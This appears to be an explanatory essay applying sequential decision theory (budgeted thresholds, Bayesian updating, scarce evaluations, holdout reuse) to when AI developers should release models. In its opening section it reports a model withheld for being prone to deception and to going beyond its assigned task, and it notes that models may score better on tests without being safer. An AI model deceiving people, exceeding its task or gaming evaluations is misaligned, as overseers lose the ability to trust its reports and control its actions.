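# Timing irreversible deployment decisions with limited budgets and imperfect readiness signals

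## The decision problem: few chances, no undoing, uncertain signs

Sequential decision theory is the study of successive choices, each of which changes what is possible later. Some of its hardest problems concern a decision-maker who can act only a few times, cannot undo an action, and has imperfect evidence about when to act. The best-known related problem is the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews applicants in turn and must hire or reject each on the spot. Investors face a similar problem when they decide when to exercise an option, as do AI developers when they decide which models to release.

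Suppose a developer expects to finish five versions of an AI system, one each quarter, and may release at most two. A regulator's licence or the staff's capacity to support releases might set the limit. Each version gets a safety score. Safe versions tend to score higher, but some dangerous versions score well and some safe ones score badly. The developer must decide on each version before seeing the next, and cannot recall a version after releasing it. If the first version scores moderately well, releasing it uses one of the two chances on a system that may be unsafe. Holding it back keeps both chances for the four later versions, which are still untested and may be no safer.

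OpenAI made a choice of this general kind in September 2026, when it cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done poorly on alignment tests. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The theory is about where to put that bar and whether it should move as chances run out.

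### The parts of the problem

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) describes a problem with the same structure. A caseworker in a homelessness service follows a default rule for assigning scarce housing but may override it K times in T periods. An override used today is not available tomorrow, when a household that would benefit far more might arrive.

The developer's horizon is five decision dates, and the budget is two releases. The state is the pair (τ, k), where τ is the number of decision dates left and k is the number of releases left, so the developer starts at (5, 2). The action is to release or to withhold. Withholding the first version moves the state to (4, 2), and releasing it moves the state to (4, 1). The payoff is the benefit or harm from each action, measured on a common scale. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state and score, using only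 what the developer has seen so far. "Release the two safest of the five" is not a policy, because nobody can know which two those are until the fifth version has arrived.

One part of the developer's problem has no counterpart in the caseworker's. Pokharel and colleagues let the caseworker see exactly how much good an override would do. The developer never sees readiness, the unknown fact of whether a version is safe to release, and has only a readiness signal: a test result, a score or an expert's verdict. (Treating readiness as a yes-or-no fact is itself a simplification, since a system can be safe for some users and not for others.)

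Such signals are probably noisy for current AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Commenting on the GPT-6.1 decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that no amount of testing covers everything a model might do in a new situation. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the problem in place, in which case its scores would improve without the model being any more ready to deploy.

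### What the budget limits

In the five-version case, the developer gets a score for every version without using extra resources, but has a limited number of releases for many candidates. In other cases, something other than releases may be limited.

Another laboratory might be free to release as often as it likes but have too few good tests. For example, outside experts might have time to examine only three of the next ten versions, or the laboratory might have a set of secret questions that it can use only once, because questions that leak into training data inflate later scores. This laboratory must decide, for each version, whether to use one of its remaining evaluations.

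A third developer has one system, one possible release and the budget for up to six tests. After each result it can release the system, abandon it or pay for another test. Evidence accumulates because every result bears on whether the same system is ready, so the state has to include the developer's belief p, the probability that the system is ready given the signals so far. In the simplest models of rationing releases among separate versions, by contrast, one version's score is assumed to carry no information about the next. That assumption is convenient but often doubtful, since successive versions tend to share data, code and flaws.

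### Degrees of irreversibility

An irreversible decision is one that nobody can undo, or that can be undone only at a loss close to the harm it caused. Most releases fall between fully reversible and fully irreversible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places them on a spectrum that runs from use inside the company, through hosted access and API access (where customers' software calls a model on machines the developer controls), to weights that anyone may download. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. While they stay private, the developer can update safety filters, monitor use, revoke access or shut the system down, but publishing them ends all of these powers at once.

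A company can withdraw a hosted model quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On June 12 it received a US government directive barring foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on June 12, the company apologised for the disruption and objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access on July 1, after nearly three weeks without the models for customers, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and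 Fable AI models*.

A developer cannot switch off published weights in the same way. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that a platform can take weights down but that people who have already downloaded them can keep sharing them. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models with public weights, OpenAI acknowledged that attackers could retrain the models to remove their refusals and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Besides the model as shipped, OpenAI tested versions that its staff had deliberately retrained for biological and cyber misuse, because a readiness signal for an irreversible release has to cover what other people may later do to the system.

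However, hosting alone does not make a release reversible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) states that developers of closed models can restrict or block malicious users "in theory". In practice they must first notice the misuse, and withdrawing the model does not repair the harm already done. Suppose an unready model does 10 units of harm a month and people would go on using it for 24 months. If its weights are published, the total harm is 240 units. If it is hosted, the developer notices the fault after two months and withdrawal adds 5 units, the total is 25. If noticing takes 20 months, the total is 205, and the hosted release is nearly as irreversible as the published one.

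### From a signal to a belief

Bayes' rule states how far a signal should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the system is ready divided by the probability that it is not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A test result's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that result is if the version is ready than if it is not. Suppose a version has a 50% chance of being ready, which is odds of 1. A ready version passes the test 90% of the time, and an unready version passes 30% of the time, which is the test's false-pass rate. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds rise to 3 and the chance that the version is ready rises to 75%. A failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.7 = 1/7, so the odds fall to 1/7 and the chance falls to 12.5%.

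Counting gives the same answer. Of 200 such versions, 100 are ready, and 90 of those pass. The other 100 are unready, and 30 of those pass. So 90 of the 120 versions that pass, or 75%, are ready.

Failing a readiness test can be much stronger evidence than passing one. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe, a remark that Zhang cites. If ready versions pass such a test 99% of the time and unready ones pass 60% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that a version is ready from 50% to about 2%, while a pass raises it only to 62%.

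### Calibration and conditional independence

Reviewers often report the probability that a version is ready rather than a pass or fail. These reports are calibrated if 75% of the versions a reviewer rates 75% likely to be ready are in fact ready, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated signal can still be uninformative. If half of all versions are ready, a reviewer who always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which versions are ready.

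Two signals are conditionally independent if their errors are unrelated once the true readiness is fixed. In symbols, for ready versions and again for unready ones,

P(both pass) = P(first passes) × P(second passes)

Under this definition, when one test wrongly passes an unready version, the other is no more or less likely to pass it too. Two good tests will still agree often, because both respond to whether the version is ready.

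Either property can hold without the other. In the earlier test, the pass rates were 90% and 30%, and the starting belief was 50%. Suppose two reviewers each turn a result from this test into a probability, and the developer combines their reports by multiplying the odds, which is correct when both properties hold.

| Reviewers | Each states after a pass | Truly ready after one pass | Developer's belief after two passes | Truly ready after two passes |
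|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, accurate reports | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Same test result, accurate reports | 75% | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| Separate tests, overconfident reports | 95% | 75% | 99.7% | 90% |

Reviewers who read the same test result are each calibrated, but their errors are identical, so the second report adds nothing and the developer counts one piece of evidence twice. The overconfident reviewers state the wrong probabilities, but their errors are unrelated, so two passes from them are stronger evidence than one. A record of each reviewer's past outcomes would expose the overconfidence, but the shared test shows up only in how often the two reviewers are wrong together.

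### Solving the problem backwards

The developer cannot decide what to do from a belief alone, because the value of withholding depends on what the developer will do later. Dynamic programming handles this by solving the last decision first, since no later decisions affect it, and then working backward. Its central object is the value function V(τ, k), the expected payoff from the current point onward under the best policy.

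Suppose the developer has two versions to come and one release, so the state is (2, 1). Releasing a ready version gains 10, releasing an unready one loses 20, and withholding gains nothing. If the developer believes a version is ready with probability p, the expected value of releasing it is 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20, which is positive when p is above two thirds. Each version has a 50% chance of being ready, independently of the other, and receives one of three scores.

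| Score | Chance of this score | Belief p after it | Expected payoff of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1/4 | 90% | 7 |
| Moderate | 1/4 | 70% | 1 |
| Weak | 1/2 | 20% | −14 |

Start with the second version. If the release is still unused, the developer should use it after a strong or a moderate score, since both payoffs are positive, and withhold after a weak one. Before the score arrives, that position is worth

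V(1, 1) = 1/4 × 7 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 2

Releasing the first version leaves nothing to release later, while withholding it leaves a position worth 2. After a strong score, releasing is worth 7, so the developer should release. After a moderate score, releasing is worth 1, so the developer should wait, even though releasing has a positive expected payoff. The belief needed to release is 73.3% at the first date, where 30p − 20 equals 2, compared with 66.7% at the last. The difference reflects option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open.

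The best policy therefore has an expected payoff of V(2, 1) = 1/4 × 7 + 3/4 × 2 = 3.25. A developer who released whenever the expected payoff was positive would average 3.00. One who insisted on a strong score at both dates would average about 3.06, which is below 3.25 because it means turning down a moderate score at the last date, when no later chance remains.

Pokharel and colleagues derive the same result for a caseworker with one override and two periods. The caseworker should use it now only if the gain is at least as large as the expected gain from still having it in the final period. Longer problems need more steps of the same kind. With five versions and two releases, there are only 18 pairs (τ, k), including those where time or budget has run out, and a spreadsheet can fill them in one row at a time. The inputs are harder to obtain, because the calculation requires knowing how often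 each score will occur and how often each score is right, and a laboratory with a handful of past releases has little data to estimate either.

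## When to use one of a fixed number of releases

The method that solved the two-version example works for any number of versions and any budget. Let X be the expected payoff of releasing the current version, given its score, where withholding it has a payoff of zero. (In the earlier example X was 7, 1 or −14.) The developer learns X when a version arrives and knows in advance how often each value occurs. One version's X carries no information about the next version's.

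### The recursion and its threshold

Withholding the current version leaves the developer in a position worth V(τ−1, k), while releasing it earns X and leaves a position worth V(τ−1, k−1). The value of the current position is the average, over all the values X might take, of whichever option is better:

V(τ, k) = E max{V(τ−1, k), X + V(τ−1, k−1)}

Here E stands for that average, and V is zero once the periods or the releases have run out. Releasing is at least as good as withholding when

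X ≥ V(τ−1, k) − V(τ−1, k−1)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the value of the budget unit that a release uses up. It equals what the developer expects to earn from the next period onward with k releases left, minus what they expect to earn with one fewer. In the two-version example, the threshold was V(1, 1) − V(1, 0) = 2.

The threshold depends on the past only through τ, the number of periods left, and k, the number of releases left. A developer who has withheld three good versions faces the same threshold as one who has withheld three bad ones, provided that both have the same τ and k. The threshold is zero at the last date, because a release left unused then is worthless. It is also zero whenever at least as many releases as periods remain.

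### Uniform scores, worked through

The numbers are easiest to follow when each version's score is its payoff and every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Suppose that a release saved for later is worth c. The current score falls below c with probability c, in which case the developer keeps the c. Otherwise the developer takes the score. The average of the larger amount is

E max{c, X} = c × c + (1 − c²)/2 = (1 + c²)/2

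With one release and one period, V(1, 1) = 0.5, the average score. With two periods the threshold is therefore 0.5, and V(2, 1) = (1 + 0.5²)/2 = 0.625. With three periods the threshold is 0.625, and V(3, 1) = (1 + 0.625²)/2 = 0.695.

Two releases over two periods are worth V(2, 2) = 1, since the developer releases both versions and each is worth 0.5 on average. With three periods and two releases, the threshold for releasing the first version is V(2, 2) − V(2, 1) = 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. Releasing it leaves one release over two periods, which is worth 0.625, so V(3, 2) = 0.625 + (1 + 0.375²)/2 = 1.195. Two more rows complete the case of five versions and two releases.

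| Periods left | Threshold with one release | Value with one release | Threshold with two releases | Value with two releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.695 | 0.375 | 1.195 |
| 4 | 0.695 | 0.742 | 0.500 | 1.320 |
| 5 | 0.742 | 0.775 | 0.579 | 1.409 |

This developer should release the first version if it scores at least 0.579. If it scores 0.60 and the developer releases it, one release remains for the next four periods. The threshold rises to 0.695, so the developer should withhold a second version that scores 0.65. If the first version scores 0.55 instead, the developer withholds it and keeps both releases. The threshold then falls to 0.5, so the developer should release that same second version.

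The column for one release covers a problem that Moser solved in 1956. The developer in that problem knows the distribution of scores, so it can release the very first version if it scores well enough. In the classical secretary problem, an employer learns only how each applicant ranks against the earlier ones, and so has to see some applicants before choosing. The best policy for a long list is to reject roughly the first 37% of applicants and then take the next one who beats all of them (Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi, 2019, *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems*). That policy picks the single best applicant about 37% of the time. A laboratory that has little idea what a typical score looks like is probably closer to the employer's position, and would be overconfident if it relied on the table.

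### Why the threshold moves

A larger budget lowers the threshold because each extra release is worth less than the one before. With three periods left, the first release is worth 0.695, a second adds 0.500 and a third adds only 0.305. A developer with one release saves it for a very good version, while a developer with three has to use the third on whichever version is left.

Time has the opposite effect. Each version still to come is another chance of a high score, so a release saved with four versions ahead will probably be used on a better version than one saved with only one ahead. Saving therefore becomes less valuable as the dates pass, and the threshold drops.

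Lu (2018), in *Heuristic Policies for Stochastic Knapsack Problem with Time-Varying Random Demand*, proves both properties for a seller with a fixed stock, such as an airline selling seats, who must accept or refuse each offer as it comes. The proof works backwards from the last period. If extra units are worth less and less in one period, then a unit is worth at least as much one period earlier, and together these imply that extra units are worth less and less in that earlier period too. Lu lets the distribution of offers change from period to period. Therefore, if the developer expects later versions to be safer, the threshold for a given budget starts higher but still falls towards the last date. A further inequality in the theorem implies that after a release the next threshold is at least as high as the one just cleared, as in the example above, where it rose from 0.579 to 0.695.

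The threshold falls as the deadline approaches, but only to an expected payoff of zero, so the rule never recommends a release that the developer expects to do net harm. The more serious concern is that the deadline may not be real. If the "last date" is only the end of a planning document and the developer will keep producing versions, waiting still has option value, and a developer who follows the table will release too readily.

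The opposite mistake is also possible, since a programme can end early. Goldenshluger and colleagues prove that a problem with an uncertain end date is equivalent to one with a fixed end date in which each date's payoff is multiplied by the probability that the programme lasts that long. With three versions, one release and a 20% chance that the programme closes after each version, the threshold is 0.464 at the first date and 0.4 at the second, compared with 0.625 and 0.5 when the end date is certain.

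### The assignment problem behind the rule

The rule goes back to *A Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem* (Derman, Lieberman and Ross, 1972), which solves a more general problem. In that problem, n jobs arrive one at a time, and each of n workers can take one job. Giving a job of value x to a worker of quality p earns p × x. The best policy divides the possible job values into n intervals. It gives a job in the lowest interval to the weakest remaining worker, a job in the second lowest to the next weakest, and so on up to the best. After each job, it computes new intervals for the remaining workers.

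The policy rests on Hardy's lemma, which Tsopelakos and Jacobson (2018) set out in *Optimal Policies for the Sequential Stochastic Threshold Assignment Problem*. A sum of products is largest when the two lists of numbers being multiplied are paired in order, largest with largest. For example, workers of quality 1 and 2 earn 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 when matched in order with jobs worth 3 and 4, but only 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 when the pairing is reversed.

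This becomes the release problem if k workers have quality 1 and the rest have quality 0. Assigning a version to a quality-1 worker means releasing it, and assigning it to a quality-0 worker means withholding it.

The boundaries of the intervals depend on the number of jobs and the distribution of their values, but not on the workers' qualities. For three uniform scores, the boundaries are 0.375 and 0.625, the same as the two three-period thresholds in the table. The same boundaries therefore apply if a developer has one public release and one limited pilot worth half as much as a public release. The developer should release the first version publicly if it scores above 0.625, pilot it if it scores between 0.375 and 0.625, and otherwise withhold it.

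The simple boundaries are correct only when the payoff is a product. A pilot must have half the benefit of a public release when the version is good and half the harm when it is bad. Many pilots are run because they reduce harm more than they reduce benefit, and the simple boundaries are wrong for those pilots. Derman and colleagues also give a policy for more general payoffs, and Kennedy later extended the basic result to job values that are correlated over time.

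### How well simpler rules do

When many versions remain, the thresholds are easy to approximate because they approach quantiles of the score distribution, as Albright and Derman showed. *Phase transition in a sequential assignment problem on graphs* (2015) restates their result. A developer who can release a tenth of the remaining versions should require a score that only a tenth of versions reach. For uniform scores, the threshold with k releases and τ versions left is about 1 − k/τ. Even with only five versions and two releases, this gives 0.6, close to the exact 0.579.

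Applying several rules to those five uniform scores shows how much the exact thresholds are worth.

| Rule for five versions and two releases | Average total payoff |
|---|---|
| Release the first two versions | 1.000 |
| Keep one threshold throughout (0.46 is the best choice) | 1.342 |
| Use 1 − k/τ, recalculated at each date | 1.408 |
| Use the exact thresholds | 1.409 |
| Pick the two highest scores with hindsight | 1.500 |

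The recalculated rule of thumb loses almost nothing, while the best constant threshold loses about 5%. In *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, Arlotto and Gurvich (2017) found that this gap widens as the number of candidates grows, for scores that take a finite number of values. A policy that compares the remaining budget with the remaining time has a shortfall from perfect hindsight that stays below a fixed limit, however many candidates there are. The shortfall generally grows with the square root of the number of candidates for policies that do not adapt to the remaining budget.

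So a laboratory that writes a single score into its release policy probably gives up more than one that approximates the thresholds crudely but updates them. (A constant threshold has other advantages, such as being harder to argue down under commercial pressure, which the model ignores.)

### Releases that use unequal amounts of the budget

A developer's real limit is often staff or computing capacity, and a major release uses more of it than a minor one. Operations researchers call this the dynamic and stochastic knapsack problem. In the version that Kleywegt and Papastavrou (1998), in *The Dynamic and Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, define, items arrive at random times, each with a size and a reward that become known on arrival, and the decision-maker accepts or rejects each one. With one arrival per period and a remaining capacity c, an item of size w that fits is worth accepting when

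X ≥ V(τ−1, c) − V(τ−1, c−w)

The same principle applies, since the right-hand side is still the value of the capacity used up. But the threshold now depends on the item's size and may no longer fall as the budget grows.

Suppose the current version is a minor one that needs one support team and is worth 3. The next and last version is a major one that will need two teams and will certainly be worth 10. With one team, the developer should release the minor version, because one team can't support the major one. With two teams, the developer should withhold the minor version, since releasing it would forfeit the 10. With three teams, the developer can release both. More capacity therefore makes the developer first more selective and then less. Lu's numerical example, with two prices and orders of one to four units, shows the same irregularity in the value function.

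Another special case makes every item equally valuable and lets only the sizes vary. The threshold is then a maximum size, and the aim is to fit in as many items as possible. Arlotto, Kuo and Xie (2026), in *Reoptimization in the dynamic and stochastic knapsack problem*, illustrate it with a capacity of 1 and sizes spread uniformly between 0 and 1. If the decision-maker accepts everything of size h or less, the average use of capacity per period is h²/2. Spreading the remaining capacity x evenly over τ periods therefore gives

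h = √(2x/τ)

With 200 items to come and all the capacity left, the maximum size is 0.1. Arlotto and colleagues compared this policy, which recalculates the maximum at every step, with one that fixes it at the start and with the exact solution by dynamic programming. For large numbers of items, all three accept about √(2T) of T items on average, which is 20 out of 200. The variance of the number accepted is about 9.1 under the fixed policy and about 6.7 under the other two. Adapting to the remaining budget can thus make outcomes more predictable even when it barely changes the average, which matters to a developer who will go through the sequence only once.

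### How often to act depends on shape, not scale

The thresholds are in units of payoff, and people who agree on which versions are better may still disagree on how much a good release is worth. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for one broad class of problems, this disagreement does not affect how often to act.

In their model, two households arrive in each period. The default rule serves the needier one, and an override serves the other. Each household's benefit from the housing is a + sB, where B is drawn at random from a base distribution, a shifts every benefit by the same amount, and s > 0 scales B. An override helps only if the less needy household would benefit more, and the gain is then the difference between the two benefits. Subtracting one benefit from the other cancels a and leaves s as a common factor, so the gain is s × Z, where the distribution of Z depends only on the base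 distribution. Z is zero in half of all periods, because in those periods the needier household would also benefit more.

By the theorem, the optimal threshold with τ periods and k overrides left is s × θ(τ, k), where θ(τ, k) does not depend on a or s. The caseworker overrides when s × Z ≥ s × θ(τ, k), which is equivalent to Z ≥ θ(τ, k), so the scale does not affect the probability of acting.

The proof is by induction on the number of periods. Let W(τ, k) be the extra value of holding k overrides, over and above the default rule. With no periods left it is zero, which is s × 0. Now suppose that with τ − 1 periods left W equals s × w for every budget, where w does not depend on a or s. Then

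W(τ, k) = E max{s × w(τ−1, k), s × Z + s × w(τ−1, k−1)}
= s × E max{w(τ−1, k), Z + w(τ−1, k−1)}

Multiplying two numbers by the same positive factor doesn't change which is larger, so s can be moved outside the maximum. W(τ, k) is again s times a quantity that doesn't depend on a or s. The threshold is a difference between two values of W, so it also has the factor s. Pokharel and colleagues point out that the argument still holds if the budget is topped up at random, provided that the top-ups are unrelated to the gains.

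The scaling property also holds in the developer's problem, but a does not cancel. In the two-version example, doubling both the gain of 10 and the loss of 20 leaves the belief needed at the first date at 73.3%. Doubling only the loss raises the belief needed even at the last date, from 66.7% to 80%. A laboratory therefore doesn't have to agree on the dollar value of a good release, but it does have to agree on how bad a harmful one would be by comparison.

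The rate of acting depends on the shape of the distribution, especially the thickness of its upper tail, meaning how often very large gains occur. Pokharel and colleagues simulated one override over two periods, with a million draws for each distribution. Stretching an exponential distribution a hundredfold moved the threshold from 0.05 to 5.0 but left the chance of acting in the first period at 30.3%. The next table shows the effect of shape. The average benefit to a household is 1 in its first four rows.

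| Distribution of benefits | Threshold in the first period | Chance of acting in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull, thinner tail | 0.371 | 33.2% |
| Weibull, thicker tail | 0.581 | 27.9% |
| Lognormal, small spread | 0.276 | 32.2% |
| Lognormal, large spread | 0.711 | 19.8% |
| Gamma, almost no variation relative to the mean | – | 34.5% |
| Pareto, extremely thick tail | – | 3.8% |
| Lognormal, extremely large spread | – | 0.6% |

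A gain of 0.5 would justify an override under the thinner Weibull tail but not under the thicker one, where a much larger gain might come later. With the two extreme distributions at the bottom, the caseworker almost always waits. Pokharel and colleagues warn that the estimates for these two distributions are unstable because a few enormous draws dominate them.

They also simulated 20 periods with five overrides. The caseworker saved most of the overrides for the final periods when gains had a thick (Pareto) tail, but had a nearly constant chance of acting throughout when the tail was thin (half-normal).

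The figures that Pokharel and colleagues report support a weaker claim than their description of thin-tailed spending as "front-loaded". In their two-period model, a caseworker who sees a gain is more likely to act on it in the first period than in the second only if the overall chance of acting in the first period exceeds one third. Of the distributions they report, only the nearly constant Gamma exceeds that threshold, at 34.5%, while the thin-tailed half-normal reaches 33.2%. Thin tails seem to even out spending across the two periods far more than they shift it towards the first, so the theory gives only modest support to Pokharel and colleagues' reading of the St. Louis caseworker data, in which overrides come early.

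A developer's timing should therefore depend on how unequal the opportunities are. If successive versions differ only a little in value, waiting gains little and the developer can release at a steady rate. If one version in twenty might be worth more than all the others combined, the developer should save most of the release budget for it.

### Scores with known noise

So far the score has been the payoff itself. Suppose now that a score S is correct only with probability r. Otherwise it is a random draw between 0 and 1, unrelated to the version's true value. The developer knows r but cannot tell which scores are correct. When the score is wrong, the true value averages 1/2, so the expected payoff of releasing a version with score S is

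rS + (1 − r)/2

Because the scores are noisy, the expected payoff is closer to the average than the score is. If r = 0.5, a score of 0.9 means an expected payoff of 0.7, and a score of 0.1 means 0.3.

Suppose also that the developer will use the whole budget, because a contract requires it or because every release has a positive payoff, as here. Adding up the formula over the k versions released gives

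r × (total of their scores) + k × (1 − r)/2

The first term is r times the total that the developer was maximising when scores were exact. The second term is the same whichever versions the developer releases. So as long as r is above zero, the policy that was best for exact scores is still best, with the same thresholds on S.

The value falls, however, because the developer's choices now do less to improve the outcome:

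| State | First threshold on the score | Value, exact scores | Value, r = 0.5 | Value, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three periods, one release | 0.625 | 0.695 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Three periods, two releases | 0.375 | 1.195 | 1.098 | 1.000 |
| Five periods, two releases | 0.579 | 1.409 | 1.205 | 1.000 |

Noise halves the benefit of being selective when r is 0.5 and removes it when r is 0. This fits a result in the literature. *Stochastic Sequential Assignment Problem with Arrivals* (Righter, 2011) shows that total value increases when job values become more variable, and noise makes expected payoffs less variable. At r = 0.5 they range only from 0.25 to 0.75, so there is less to gain by being selective.

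The thresholds stay the same only because the developer uses every release. In safety decisions, a developer can usually leave a release unused, and often should. Suppose each release also carries a fixed expected loss of 0.6, so that the average version is not worth releasing. Two versions are still to come, and the developer can release at most one of them.

| | Exact scores | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
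| Threshold on the score at the first date | 0.680 | 0.745 |
| Threshold on the score at the last date | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| Value at the start | 0.131 | 0.039 |

Noise now makes the developer stricter and removes about 70% of the value. At the last date the score must be at least 0.5 + 0.1/r, so if r is below 0.2 no score is high enough and the developer should never release. A developer who treated the noisy scores as exact would release some versions at an expected loss. If the cost were 0.4, the average version would be worth releasing, and noise would lower the last threshold, from 0.4 to 0.3 at r = 0.5. Whether a noisy test should make the developer more or less cautious therefore depends on whether the developer would release without a test.

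In this model, the errors grow with the stakes. If every payoff were ten times as large, a wrong score would be a random draw from a range ten times as wide. Many real measurements instead have errors of a fixed size. A benchmark might be accurate to within three points whether the versions differ by two points or by forty. Pokharel and colleagues think the optimal rule could still be a threshold on the expected gain given the signal. They expect the rate of acting to remain independent of scale when the noise scales with the gain, but write that "it is unclear" whether it would when the noise has a fixed size.

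A small example shows that the rate can change. A developer has two versions and one release. Each version is worth 0 or 8 with equal probability, and its score is its true value plus an error, which is +3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. A worthless version scores −1 or 3 and a valuable one scores 7 or 11, so the developer can always tell them apart and releases the first version 50% of the time.

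If the values are halved to 0 and 4 and the errors stay the same, a score of 3 can come from either kind of version. Three times in four it comes from a valuable one, so the expected payoff is 3. That is above the threshold of 2, the average value of the version still to come, so the developer releases the first version after a score of 3 or 7, which happens 62.5% of the time. This two-value example shows that the theorem does not extend to every kind of fixed-size noise, though the effect could be much smaller for the smoother distributions that Pokharel and colleagues had in mind.

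## When a scarce safety evaluation is worth using

So far, we have assumed that the laboratory can score every version without using up a limited supply of tests. A laboratory with too few good tests must also decide which versions to test. A test is worth using only if its result could change what the laboratory does.

### What one test is worth

The earlier test passes 90% of ready versions and 30% of unready ones. With the earlier payoffs of 10 and −20, a release is worthwhile when the laboratory believes the version is more than two-thirds likely to be ready. If the laboratory may release as many versions as it likes, the value of a test is the expected payoff with it minus the expected payoff without it.

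| Belief before the test | Payoff without the test | Payoff with the test | Worth of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 67% | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

If the laboratory's initial belief is 20%, a pass raises it only to 43%, so the laboratory withholds the version whatever the result. At 90%, a failure lowers the belief to 56% and reverses the decision, but failures are rare. The test has no value when the initial belief is below 40% or above about 93%.

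If the laboratory has fewer tests than versions, the worth of a test replaces X in the recursion for V(τ, k). Suppose two versions remain, one test is left and the four beliefs in the table are equally likely. A test saved for the second version is worth 1.5 on average. The laboratory should therefore test the first version if its belief is 67% and save the test if it is 20% or 90%. At 50%, the two choices are equally good.

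### How an evaluation gets used up

Some tests destroy the thing being tested, as when a manufacturer has to blow a fuse to find out whether it blows at the right current. Testing an AI model doesn't destroy it, so the scarce resource is usually the test itself or the time of the people who run it. A staged temptation, such as a password left where the model can steal it, may stop working once descriptions of it reach the training data.

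SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public code repositories, lost its value as an evaluation because models had seen some of its problems in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for certain tasks. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. It concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming ability.

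A test can also become less reliable while its questions stay secret. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, 100 of which the organisers kept hidden and used in four competitions between 2020 and 2024. They gave participants about 10,000 scores on those 100 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) warned that each score could reveal a tiny amount about the hidden tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that participants could infer something about the puzzles by changing a submission and seeing how its score moved. This evidence shows that the risk was large, but neither report measures how far the scores had drifted from true ability.

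The organisers responded by using different tasks for the running leaderboard and the final result. The successor test has 120 tasks for each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The competition platform Kaggle uses a similar split, which *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes as a defence against teams that reconstruct the answers through repeated submissions. A laboratory could likewise use one set of safety questions during development and keep another for the release decision.

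### Why reuse weakens a hidden test set

A holdout set is data set aside for testing. A model's score on it is a fair estimate of performance on new data only if the model does not depend on the holdout data. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) points out that a team creates this dependence as soon as it modifies its model in response to a holdout score.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the problem on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. No classifier can predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The classifier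 scored over 63% on the holdout set because the analyst had used that set to choose attributes, and so had fitted the classifier to its chance correlations.

A simple counting argument from the same paper bounds how misleading such reuse can be. Suppose a laboratory tests a version on 1,000 randomly drawn questions that played no part in building it. The chance that its score is wrong by more than 8.5 percentage points is at most about one in a million. Suppose instead that the laboratory has already seen k pass-or-fail results from the same questions and used them to design the next version. There are 2^k possible sequences of results, and each could lead to a different next version, so the chance of an error that large is at most 2^k times one in a million. That is about 0.1% after 10 results, but it exceeds 100% after 20, at which point the bound guarantees nothing.

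The bound is much lower if failures are rare. If the laboratory retires the questions after a second failure, 20 results can form only 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 sequences instead of more than a million, and the bound is about 0.02%. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in their SparseValidate algorithm. The idea suggests that a laboratory should report only a pass or a failure from its secret questions and submit only versions it already expects to pass.

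Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, gives out more information but controls it. An analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy. The algorithm then follows these steps:

1. It calculates the quantity on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two values are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that they were close.
3. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised margin, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget B.
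4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

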